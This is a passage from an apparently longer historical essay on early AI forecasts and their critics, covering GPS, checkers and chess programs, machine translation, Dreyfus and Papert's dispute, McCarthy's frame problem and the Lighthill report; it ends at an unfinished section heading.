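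One of the puzzles GPS solved was the Tower of Hanoi. Three discs sit on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to the right-hand peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes like this:

1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The other two discs are on top of it, so the new goal is to move the medium disc to the middle peg.
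2. The small disc is in the way of that. It goes to the right-hand peg, and the medium disc goes to the middle.
3. Now the small disc occupies the peg that the large disc needs. It moves onto the medium disc, and the large disc goes to the right.
4. The most important remaining difference is the position of the medium disc. The small disc moves off it to the left-hand peg, the medium disc goes to the right, and the small disc follows.

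That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. Three discs have only 27 arrangements (3^3), so a blind search would also find the answer quickly. Ten discs have 59,049, and means-ends analysis still makes no wrong moves, but only because it deals with larger discs before smaller ones. A person had to supply that ranking, which is most of the insight the puzzle requires, along with the legal moves and the table of operations.

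Other puzzles suited the method less well. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, two people have to row back, which makes the difference from the goal larger. GPS solved this puzzle too. By 1969 it had handled eleven kinds of problem, including simple integrals and a monkey that needs a box to reach some bananas. All were small, and someone had first translated each one into the program's terms.

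Newell and Simon were fairly careful about GPS in 1961, calling it "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. In December 1962 Newell reviewed the difficulties of organising such programs. By Dreyfus's account, Newell admitted that most of these were still at least partly unsolved, and nobody had reported further progress by 1965.

Other programs could also depend heavily on someone else's choice of description. In the 1960s Thomas Evans of MIT wrote a program for the geometric puzzles in intelligence tests, where figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of several answers. The *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* explains the method with an answer a child might give. You get from A to B by moving the big circle down, and from C to figure 3 by moving the big triangle down. Once a program describes each change this way, it only has to find the answer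 whose description matches best. That makes the puzzle much less mysterious, but the programmer supplied the vocabulary of circles, triangles and movements.

### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the most successful game program of the 1950s, which played checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, such as the difference in pieces. It learned by comparing the score it gave a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, then adjusting the weights to bring the two closer. It could also practise by playing against itself. By 1955 it played what Samuel called a fairly interesting game.

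In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom Dreyfus describes as a former Connecticut champion. That win became famous, but the program's later losses are much less well known. Nealey won a return match by post with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the two contenders for the world title each played the program four times and won every game. The program played at the level of a good amateur, still far below the best players, even in a game with far fewer possibilities than chess.

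The early chess programs were weaker. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote one that beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. The following year Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on the full board. It considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead, which gives 2,401 sequences (7^4), and it took about eight minutes per move. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program meant to choose moves more as people do. It had separate goals, such as controlling the centre, and generated moves for each. It played only five or six recorded games, all poorly, and lost the last official one to the ten-year-old. Newell, Shaw and Simon judged all three programs mediocre and about equally good.

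The language they used was a handicap here too. Its designers estimated that choosing one strong move would take about an hour, according to *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*.

Simon did better with part of the game. In the early 1960s he reported a program that found checkmates as difficult as any on record. It did this by considering only attacks in which nearly every move is a check. A player in check has few legal replies, so there were few sequences to search. Dreyfus complained that Simon mentioned this restriction without emphasising it, and that he implied similar rules would explain how masters play the middle game, where most moves are not forced.

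Chess programs improved significantly within two years of 1965, when Dreyfus could still write that they had barely improved in nine years. In late 1966 Richard Greenblatt, a young programmer at MIT, began a program called Mac Hack, which used about fifty rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. In tournaments it considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two turns, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth. That allows at most 127,575 sequences, compared with 24.3 million if it had examined all of 30 possible moves at each turn.

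Mac Hack entered the Massachusetts amateur championship in January 1967, where it lost four games and drew one. In its next tournament it won a game, becoming the first program to beat a person under tournament conditions. Over four tournaments that year it won three games, drew three and lost twelve. Its rating was around 1400, about that of an ordinary club player, while master level began at 2200. When Simon's ten years ended in November 1967, the best chess program was respectable but far from the world championship.

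### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, in New York, a team from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar for deciding when to swap the order of two words or which of two English meanings to choose. The team had picked the sentences to suit the rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

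Early work on mechanical dictionaries also went quickly. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first one, later recalled that the idea of fully automatic, high-quality translation had "blossomed like a vigorous weed" at the time.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who was the first person to work full-time on machine translation, reviewed the field in 1960. Dreyfus quotes his explanation of why so many researchers had thought a working system was close. They had solved many problems readily, and did not see that these were "indeed many but just the simplest ones". The few that remained were very hard. This mistake differs from simple overconfidence, because a researcher who has solved nine problems out of ten in a year can reasonably expect to finish soon if the tenth is like the others.

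Bar-Hillel's best-known example of a hard problem is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the neighbouring words show which kind of pen is meant. A translation program would need information about the usual sizes of things, and other sentences would require other facts. Bar-Hillel thought giving a machine something like a universal encyclopedia was out of the question, and recommended that machines help human translators instead.

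By 1964, five US government agencies had been funding machine translation research for years, and had spent about $16 million on it in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary. That year they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by the sceptical John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

In its 1966 report, the ALPAC committee found no shortage of human translators and concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It also found that the machine-translated sentences from 1954 read better than recent output. The 1954 team had chosen its own sentences, while the later programs were given ordinary scientific articles. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it favoured research in linguistics and tools to help translators.

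Pierce's scepticism may have influenced the report, which mainly covered what American agencies needed, Russian science in English. Machine translation continued. The US Air Force began using a system called Systran in 1970, because rough translations were good enough for readers who only wanted the gist of a Russian document. In Canada, a program called Météo translated weather forecasts from 1977 onwards. It did this well because forecasts use few words and very few grammatical constructions. Neither system came close to what Dostert had hoped for.

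### SHRDLU and Shakey

Winograd's SHRDLU avoided Bar-Hillel's problem because it dealt only with a microworld, for which it had a complete record of every object and its position. When a user told it to grasp the pyramid and there were several, it replied "I don't understand which pyramid you mean". It could work out from the earlier conversation what "it" or "the one" referred to, and if the user asked why it had moved a block, it could trace the move to the goal it had served. If a block was in the way, SHRDLU cleared it off first without being told to.

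SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and action better than any earlier program. But the long dialogue that made it famous did not represent ordinary use. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd said he had worked through the dialogue line by line. The program would probably have answered questions close in form and content to those in the dialogue, but it might not have answered others. He had not tried to make the program usable by a stranger who wanted to move blocks around, and said the pressure at the time was to produce something he could demonstrate.

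Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, had a television camera, a range finder, bump detectors and a radio link to a large computer. It moved around a few rooms containing big, plainly painted blocks and wedges. Its builders chose the paint and lighting so that the camera could detect edges.

Shakey could plan its actions within those rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, used means-ends analysis, as GPS had, and described each action by the conditions it required and the facts it made true or false. For example, the robot had to be next to a doorway to go through it, and would then be in the next room. In one experiment the researchers told Shakey to push a block off a platform that it could not climb. It found a ramp in another part of the room, pushed the ramp against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off.

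Shakey could do far less than Darrach described in Life, but more than Crevier's remark about straight corridors suggests. Its main strength was planning. Its vision was slow and unreliable even in rooms that the researchers had arranged for it, and it often had to check its position because its wheels slipped.

### Why chess improved and translation stalled

In nearly all these cases, a person had decided beforehand what the relevant objects were, what could happen to them and what counted as success. People gave the Logic Theorist its axioms, GPS its table of operations and Shakey its painted blocks. The programs then did a real part of the remaining work, usually on small examples. Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty throughout the field, and took it as evidence that digital computers were the wrong tool.

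But the difficulties were less serious for chess programs, which had a stable problem to work on. The rules fit on a page, so nobody had to add facts about the world as the programs got stronger, and tournament ratings showed whether a change had helped. A better filter or a faster computer made a program slightly stronger. In 1973 a group at Northwestern University, whose program had won most of the early computer championships, gave up filtering and went back to examining every legal move, because computers had become fast enough for this to be worthwhile. Three years later, at a tournament in California, its program won the section for class B players, who were a level or so above Mac Hack.

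Translation programs did not improve with effort in the same way. A bigger dictionary gave each word more possible meanings, and a fuller grammar gave each sentence more possible structures, so the program could end up with more options and no better way to choose among them. There was also no easy, agreed test of quality, so ALPAC had to ask people to judge the results.

The 1958 claim that "only moderate extrapolation" was needed was roughly right about the direction of progress in chess but badly wrong about the date. Applied to translation, it would have been wrong about both, at least with the methods of the time. The first demonstrations gave little indication of this difference, and in 1957 the translated sentences looked considerably more impressive than the chess.

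## The view that digital programs were the wrong means: Dreyfus and Papert's reply

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of an informal talk that Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, gave in August 1964 at RAND, where the Logic Theorist was developed. Dreyfus thought that chess programs and translation programs had run into trouble for the same reason. He argued that people do not solve most problems by working through exact steps, that a digital computer can work only that way, and that programs would therefore soon stop getting better at most of what people do.

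Papert replied in a draft memo of January 1968. He was rude about Dreyfus's competence on almost every page, but he also separated three claims that are easy to confuse: that digital computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. He thought the existence of a limit had no bearing on research until someone could say where it was, and Dreyfus relied on the claim of stagnation to do that.

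### Stagnation and how to measure it

Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of these fields he found early success, based on easy tasks or low-quality results on hard ones, followed by diminishing returns. He said he was judging researchers only by their own expectations. One of his examples was the print reader. In 1957 Edwin Reifler, a translation researcher, expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Two years later Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, reported that the best estimates were now five years. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines for very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

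Papert answered that a print reader was so simple in principle that it hardly counted as AI. The difficulty was making one that read more cheaply than a human transcriber, and by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. He did not say whether any of them could read an ordinary book, which is closer to what Reifler had promised.

Papert's general complaint was that Dreyfus never explained how to measure progress, or how much of it would prove him wrong. Most of the experiments Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, so he was bound to find early successes and little after them. Papert compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By the 1960s, the people solving the problems of supersonic flight often could not build or fly an aeroplane. AI researchers, he argued, had similarly moved on from complete demonstrations to technical problems,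 and an outsider who counted only finished machines would mistake this for stagnation.

This is a reasonable warning, but researchers in a field that really had stagnated could make the same excuse. Papert had no general measure of progress either. He pointed to chess programs, which had indeed improved. The evidence on machine translation favoured Dreyfus, since the ALPAC committee had compared old and new output in 1966 and found no improvement.

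### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus argued that even steady progress might not lead to the goal. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The climber can keep getting closer for a while, but he will never reach the moon by climbing. Dreyfus's example from AI was a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary. The anthology presents the program as an "important initial step" towards discovering how people understand language.

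The first-step fallacy, as it later became known, is the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to solving the full problem. Dreyfus did not use the phrase in 1965. In a 2012 paper he credited it to Bar-Hillel, whose remark about translators solving "just the simplest" problems expresses much the same idea. The phrase was in use by 1982, when a Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser said that AI researchers had often succumbed to the fallacy, and that those who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion.

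Exposing the fallacy shows only that early success is poor evidence of a continuous path, not that the path is broken. Dreyfus saw this, and asked whether progress in AI was more like climbing a tree, where it stops abruptly, or like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last but there is no sudden break. To show that it was like climbing a tree, he needed to find something that people do and programs could not.

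### Three human abilities

Dreyfus called the first such ability fringe consciousness. His evidence came from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had quoted thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then calculates: if I push this pawn and the bishop retreats, I can give check and take the rook. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out". Simon believed that an unconscious search, guided by good heuristics, led the player to the rook. Dreyfus asked why anyone with such a fast and accurate unconscious search would switch at that moment to a slow conscious one.

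Dreyfus thought that things at the edge of our attention change how we see what we are looking at. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because we are vaguely aware of the rooms behind it. Similarly, he thought, pieces all over the chessboard make one corner look promising before the player has considered any of them separately.

People can also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared GPS with a person solving the same logic problem aloud. One rule lets anyone who knows "A and B" conclude A and also B. GPS considered the two halves of this rule separately, while the person used both at once. Later the person realised that an earlier step was a mistake and went back to correct it, which GPS could not do. Newell and Simon recorded five such differences and treated them as details still to be added to the program. Dreyfus compared the two men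 to the ancient astronomers who kept adding epicycles, or extra circles, to save a false theory of the planets.

Dreyfus had better evidence in a planning method that Newell, Shaw and Simon devised for these logic problems. They divided the twelve rules of the logic into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, such as shortening "P or P" to "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that left out the small changes, then used that solution as a plan for the original. But people had sorted the rules before the programming began, and Dreyfus considered that sorting to be the insight. The Tower of Hanoi supports his view, since there too a person specified which differences mattered most to GPS.

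The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test. Neither meaning is exact, but each is exact enough for the purpose. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could use any of them, which would be circular because each word's meaning depends on the others.

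Dreyfus thought that recognising a painting as a Cézanne draws on all three abilities. We compare the painting with a typical Cézanne, even if no list of features fits everything Cézanne painted. Dreyfus took this idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that members of a family can resemble one another without all sharing any single feature.

### Papert on what Dreyfus could not imagine

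Papert thought most of these arguments were irrelevant, because we can learn little about how a machine must work from how our thinking feels. A chess program can check every piece one after another, and has to do so just to find its legal moves. Whether a person finds the undefended rook the same way is a question for psychologists.

Papert also accused Dreyfus of considering only the most obvious method for each task and concluding, when it failed, that no method could work. He called this the "unthinkable fallacy". One example is the supposed circle of meanings. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, x depends on y and y depends on x, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus also thought a computer could never search a long list of facts in time. According to Papert, he imagined the computer reading the entire telephone directory to find one number,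 when alphabetical order makes that unnecessary.

Some of Dreyfus's claims were easier to check. An outline drawing of a transparent cube seems to face first one way and then the other, and Dreyfus wrote that a digital machine could not interpret it both ways. Papert replied that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which divided drawings of scenes into solid objects, could easily be used to do so. Dreyfus also expected a machine to be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Papert knew of programs that erred in the same direction as people.

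Papert also thought Dreyfus sometimes compared computers with people who do not exist. Someone betting on a horse race might need to know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a program could not check every such fact, and that if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that any ordinary person will also sometimes do worse than another.

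Papert answered the argument about family resemblance with a thought experiment in which a sealed computer sorts blocks into two piles. Someone who watched it for long enough could describe its rule approximately but might never find the exact one, and might well conclude that no program could simulate a computer.

These replies refute Dreyfus's arguments that the tasks were impossible, but they don't show that anyone knew how to do them. Papert's equations are easy to solve because someone has already written down how x and y are related, but nobody could write down how the words in an ordinary Russian article are related. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in speech, vision and language. The programs he offered as examples succeeded in narrow settings. One, by Daniel Bobrow, could read algebra problems in English because it interpreted every story as a description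 of an algebraic relationship.

### Four areas, and the line between chess and checkers

Dreyfus used the three abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas, and expected digital programs to do well in only two of them.

| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | Prospects for digital programs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Good |
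| Non-formal | Using everyday language, guessing riddles, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics, finding complex patterns in noise | Slight |

Dreyfus believed that researchers kept mistaking success in an easy area for progress in a hard one. For example, they had built a mechanical dictionary and concluded that full translation was close. Chess has rules as exact as those of checkers, but he thought it had too many possibilities to go through one by one, so a good player had to rely on the human abilities that programs lacked.

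Papert tested the whole scheme on its distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With only five legal moves in each position, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. With seven legal moves, which is more realistic, it would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus may have meant only that a program can sometimes follow a forced sequence for twenty moves, but Papert noted that this also happens in chess.

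Dreyfus also distinguished programs that limit how far ahead they look from programs that discard moves. Papert replied that a program can do both, in proportions that depend on the computer's power. Greenblatt's Mac Hack could examine every move for the first few turns and only the plausible ones after that. Human experience did not separate checkers from chess either, because good players of both games seem to rely on intuition. Samuel's checkers program had shown that a simple method could sometimes match that intuition.

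Papert thought Dreyfus was wrong to ask whether computers can play chess, rather than which computers can and how well. In Papert's view, Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, and never considered what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Dreyfus did write that only experiment could show how far the limit would move with faster machines and cleverer heuristics. But he immediately suggested, from a few years' slowdown, that the limit might be near.

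The later history of chess supports Papert, since programs never met the kind of barrier that Dreyfus's table implies.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, which beat him soundly. SIGART, the newsletter of an association of AI researchers, printed the game alongside the claim from Dreyfus's paper that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction, and Simon advised him to recover his sense of humour.

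Dreyfus was right about that sentence, which describes the programs he knew in 1965. But in the summary of the same paper, he also predicted that significant developments in two of his four areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and he placed chess in one of those areas. Papert pointed out that this created a dilemma. If Mac Hack was a significant development, the prediction had failed within two years. If it was not, because it was no world champion and didn't think like a person, then programs could get better than most people without crossing Dreyfus's boundary.

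Dreyfus had conceded that the obstacle in chess was only practical, since a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. Deep Blue, a digital computer, overcame that obstacle when it beat Kasparov largely by searching.

The defeat embarrassed Dreyfus, but one game against a philosopher is weak evidence of how good Mac Hack was. Its tournament results that year are better evidence, and they put it at the level of a respectable club player.

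Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about his weak chess program and then suggesting, in an October 1962 article, that a champion program was close. Papert read the article several times and found no such claim. The article's "program" was a set of rules that people followed by hand to find checkmates, and Simon mentioned the role of checks in four places. Four months later, Newell's group published its frank verdict on the early chess programs. This is a good defence of what Simon wrote in 1962, but not of his bolder claims in 1958.

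### Digital computers and the brain

Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical object that presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could solve the equations that describe it and so produce the same behaviour. This argument is an obvious objection to any claim that digital computers cannot do what people do.

But Dreyfus denied that the argument proved anything about how people think. A computer can calculate the equilibrium of a chemical solution in a long series of steps, but the solution reaches it without calculating. The brain might likewise produce thought without such steps. He also denied that the argument offered AI researchers any practical hope, because nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving even those for the simplest reaction would take far too long. In the meantime, he recommended that people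 and digital computers work together, with people finding the promising lines and computers working out the details. In the long run, he looked to machines that were not digital.

Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often used the phrase "digital computer" sloppily, to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. This reading fits most of Dreyfus's arguments, which are about explicit rules and exact symbols. It fits his conclusion less well, because he had considered using a digital computer to imitate a different kind of process and dismissed the idea as impractical.

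### From 1965 to the neural networks of 1992

After 1965 Dreyfus emphasized the human body more, arguing in a 1967 article that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. He also doubted that a robot could play ping-pong, since the MIT robot took minutes just to pick up a block. Papert, whose joke had started the ping-pong project, replied that the delay came from a slow camera, which the researchers had chosen because it made their programs easier to change. They had cut the time to a tenth while the article was in press, and the same robot had caught a ball.

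Dreyfus expanded the 1965 paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the paper he had attacked a single assumption, that thinking consists of simple, exact steps. In the book he divided it into four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules, whatever the brain is made of.
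- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, even if people don't use such rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which a symbol can represent.

An AI researcher could give up the psychological assumption and still hope, as McCarthy did, to write down everything a person knows. Dreyfus argued that this was impossible because people understand facts against a background of skills, bodily needs and shared customs that nobody can turn into a list. In 1986, when expert systems were booming, he and his brother Stuart applied the argument to expertise. They held that experts mostly respond to a situation without consulting rules, so an engineer who interviews them for their rules will miss much of what makes them expert.

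By 1992, when a new edition of his book appeared as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus regarded symbolic AI as a failed research programme. Neural networks were harder for him to dismiss because they learn from examples, so his main objection to symbolic programs did not apply to them.

Dreyfus raised a different objection, about how a network would handle new cases. Any set of examples is consistent with many patterns. A network that has learned to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves may be detecting only the snow the wolves are standing in. He argued that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share our sense of which things are alike, and that this sense depends on our needs, our desires and the kind of body we have. He suspected that neural networks would fail, as earlier approaches had.

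The obstacle Dreyfus saw had therefore changed. In 1965 it was the digital computer, but most neural networks in 1992 were programs running on digital computers, and he did not object to them on that ground.

### Which claims held

Dreyfus's criticism of the AI methods of the 1960s has held up well. Muehlhauser expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Martin Heidegger, but after reading the 1965 paper he judged the criticism largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He did not explain those reasons in detail, and admitted that he could not read the paper as someone would have in 1965. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Papert did quote him at length, and was right about the arithmetic of checkers.

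Armstrong and colleagues were equally impressed, especially by what Dreyfus wrote about ambiguity in language. They thought his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible, but they largely discounted this because his 1965 paper so strongly suggests a limit. By 2014, when they wrote, digital programs could beat any human at chess and translate most passages understandably, and one had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, whose clues are full of double meanings. They also credited Dreyfus with foreseeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, but he doesn't deserve this credit, because Mac Hack was playing decent club chess within two years of the paper.

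Dreyfus predicted where programs would succeed as well as where they would fail. This matters because a critic who always predicts failure will be right whenever progress is slow. He expected good results in checkers and simple logic, slight ones in chess and none in everyday language. He underestimated how far programs would get, but he had the order right, since no program could hold an ordinary conversation when Deep Blue won at chess.

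His stronger thesis, that digital computers could not do such things at all, has proved wrong. Large language models are neural networks that run on digital chips and learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. They translate, hold conversations and can work out from the context that Bar-Hillel's toy box was in a playpen, though nobody gave them a list of facts about the sizes of boxes and pens. These activities belong to the area that Dreyfus called totally intractable for digital computers.

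The same models count against Dreyfus's 1992 position, because they have no bodies and no need for food or company. His defenders can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies and needs, and so indirectly picked up a human sense of which things are alike. That may well be true, but Dreyfus had argued that a network would itself have to have human needs and something like a human body.

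Modern neural networks nevertheless support part of what Dreyfus said in 1965. They do not look up explicit rules, and nobody has to decide beforehand what is essential. They also spread each function over many components, like the new type of computer that Shannon imagined in 1961. Dreyfus had quoted Shannon's suggestion with approval, but these networks are programs that run on the old type, the digital computer.

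## The view that AI needed new concepts: McCarthy, Lighthill and Brooks

By the 1970s John McCarthy agreed with Dreyfus that nobody was close to building a machine with all the abilities of a person, but he did not see the digital computer as the obstacle. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser found, he said that AI still needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he believed this would take five to 500 years.

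Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the joke to 1978 and gives a version that adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. Its serious point is that the scientific discoveries have to come before the large project. The physicists of the Manhattan Project already understood nuclear fission when they set out to build a bomb, so money and organisation could accomplish much of the remaining work. McCarthy thought AI researchers had no comparable theory to build on.

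McCarthy, or someone in his laboratory, already held this view in 1972. SAILDART (1972), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer files, includes unsigned notes, stored under his initials, in which the writer argues that DARPA should keep supporting AI research. The writer estimated that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away, because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems and because "some major stroke of genius is required", possibly more than one. The estimate is more credible because it was a strange thing to tell a sponsor, although such a wide range also gave the laboratory no deadline to meet. According to Moravec, McCarthy had given himself ten years to reach the same goal nine years earlier.

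McCarthy's range of five to 500 years is so wide that it is barely a forecast. Its geometric mean is fifty years, which counted from 1972 gives 2022. That is the same as the median answer in Michie's survey, but McCarthy attached no probabilities to the range and the match may be a coincidence. He went on using the range for decades. In answers he wrote in January 1987, preserved in SAILDART (1987), he added that some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated" and pointed out that it had taken a century to get from Mendel to the genetic code. He still gave five years or 500 in slides for a later talk.

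### Common sense and the frame problem

Common sense was the ability McCarthy most wanted to give machines. In 1958 he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would receive everyday facts as statements in logic and work out what to do. If it was told that its user was at a desk at home, that the car was also at home and that the user wanted to be at the airport, it would conclude that the user should walk to the car and drive. Bar-Hillel, who heard McCarthy present the paper, said it belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas.

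Expert systems did not change McCarthy's mind. In a 1984 paper he imagined telling MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN had no information about what dying is, and relied on a doctor to notice the danger. In *John McCarthy's Home Page*, McCarthy complained that some people were redefining AI so that a human always decides in advance which phenomena a system must take into account, a description that also fits the programs of the 1960s.

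In a 1969 paper, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to write common sense down in logic and ran into what they called the frame problem. Their example was a person who has a telephone, looks up a number and dials it. Under one rule, someone who looks up a number then knows it. Under another, someone who knows the number and has a telephone can make the call. It does not follow from these rules that the person can make the call after looking up the number, because no rule establishes that the person still has the telephone.

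A programmer can add that statement, but then has to add one for every other fact that looking up a number doesn't change, and do the same for every other action. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change, this could require up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

STRIPS, Shakey's planning program, avoided the frame problem by assuming that an action changed only what its description listed. That worked in a few tidy rooms. But if the robot pushes a box with a lamp on it into the next room, the lamp moves too, and someone has to have anticipated that.

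People seem to assume that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so a program using it can never withdraw a conclusion. McCarthy therefore wanted reasoning in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, known as non-monotonic reasoning. In 1980 he published one version, circumscription, and illustrated it with the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, which GPS had solved. Nobody who hears the puzzle proposes walking to a bridge or worries that the boat leaks. Circumscription lets a program assume that there are no bridges, leaks or other complications beyond those the stated facts require, and drop the assumption if someone mentions one.

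In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a problem with the formal rule that a program should assume as few changes as possible. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man called Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. But the rule also allowed a second story, in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred lives. Each story contains one departure from the normal course of things, so the rule gave no basis for choosing between them.

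Logicians eventually found good answers. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, for a large class of simple actions, a single rule for each changeable fact could list everything that makes it true or false. The example above would then need 1,000 rules instead of 100,000 statements. His solution was a conceptual advance on a problem that McCarthy had helped to state twenty-two years earlier, but it did not bring human-level AI noticeably closer. McCarthy still counted representation and reasoning among the remaining problems in his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*.

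### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids, surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1972. He claimed no expertise in the subject and said his report was a personal view, formed after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The Council published it with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divides the field into three categories.

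| Category | What Lighthill included | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Reading print, recognising speech, translation, theorem proving, working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped |
| B: building robots, also called the "bridge" | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, general problem solvers | Deeply discouraging |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of memory, vision, language and areas of the brain | Some respectable results, mostly of use to psychologists |

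Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, including a chess program. He thought the only good reason to build robots was to help engineers and brain researchers, and that robots had given little help to either. If robots did not connect the two groups' work, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill found that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He also criticized newer forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. In 1972, then, some researchers were still making forecasts like Simon's, though mostly in private.

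Lighthill, a mathematician, identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. It had ended hopes for general methods that could organise a large store of knowledge by themselves. Programs avoided the problem only when people gave them a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject, as in DENDRAL. Chess programs had reached the standard of a county club player, but Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had worked out how to score a position, with the computer contributing speed and reliability.

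Some researchers told Lighthill that SHRDLU had restored their optimism. He admired Winograd's thesis on the program, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for slow conversation about blocks on a table. He expected combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject.

Lighthill also made forecasts for the next twenty-five years. He expected AI to split up as its parts joined the fields that used them, and he reported a widely held view that no highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century. No such system appeared, but he was less accurate about particular tasks. He said handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but by 1997 American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops were selling dictation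 software.

### What McCarthy, Michie and others replied

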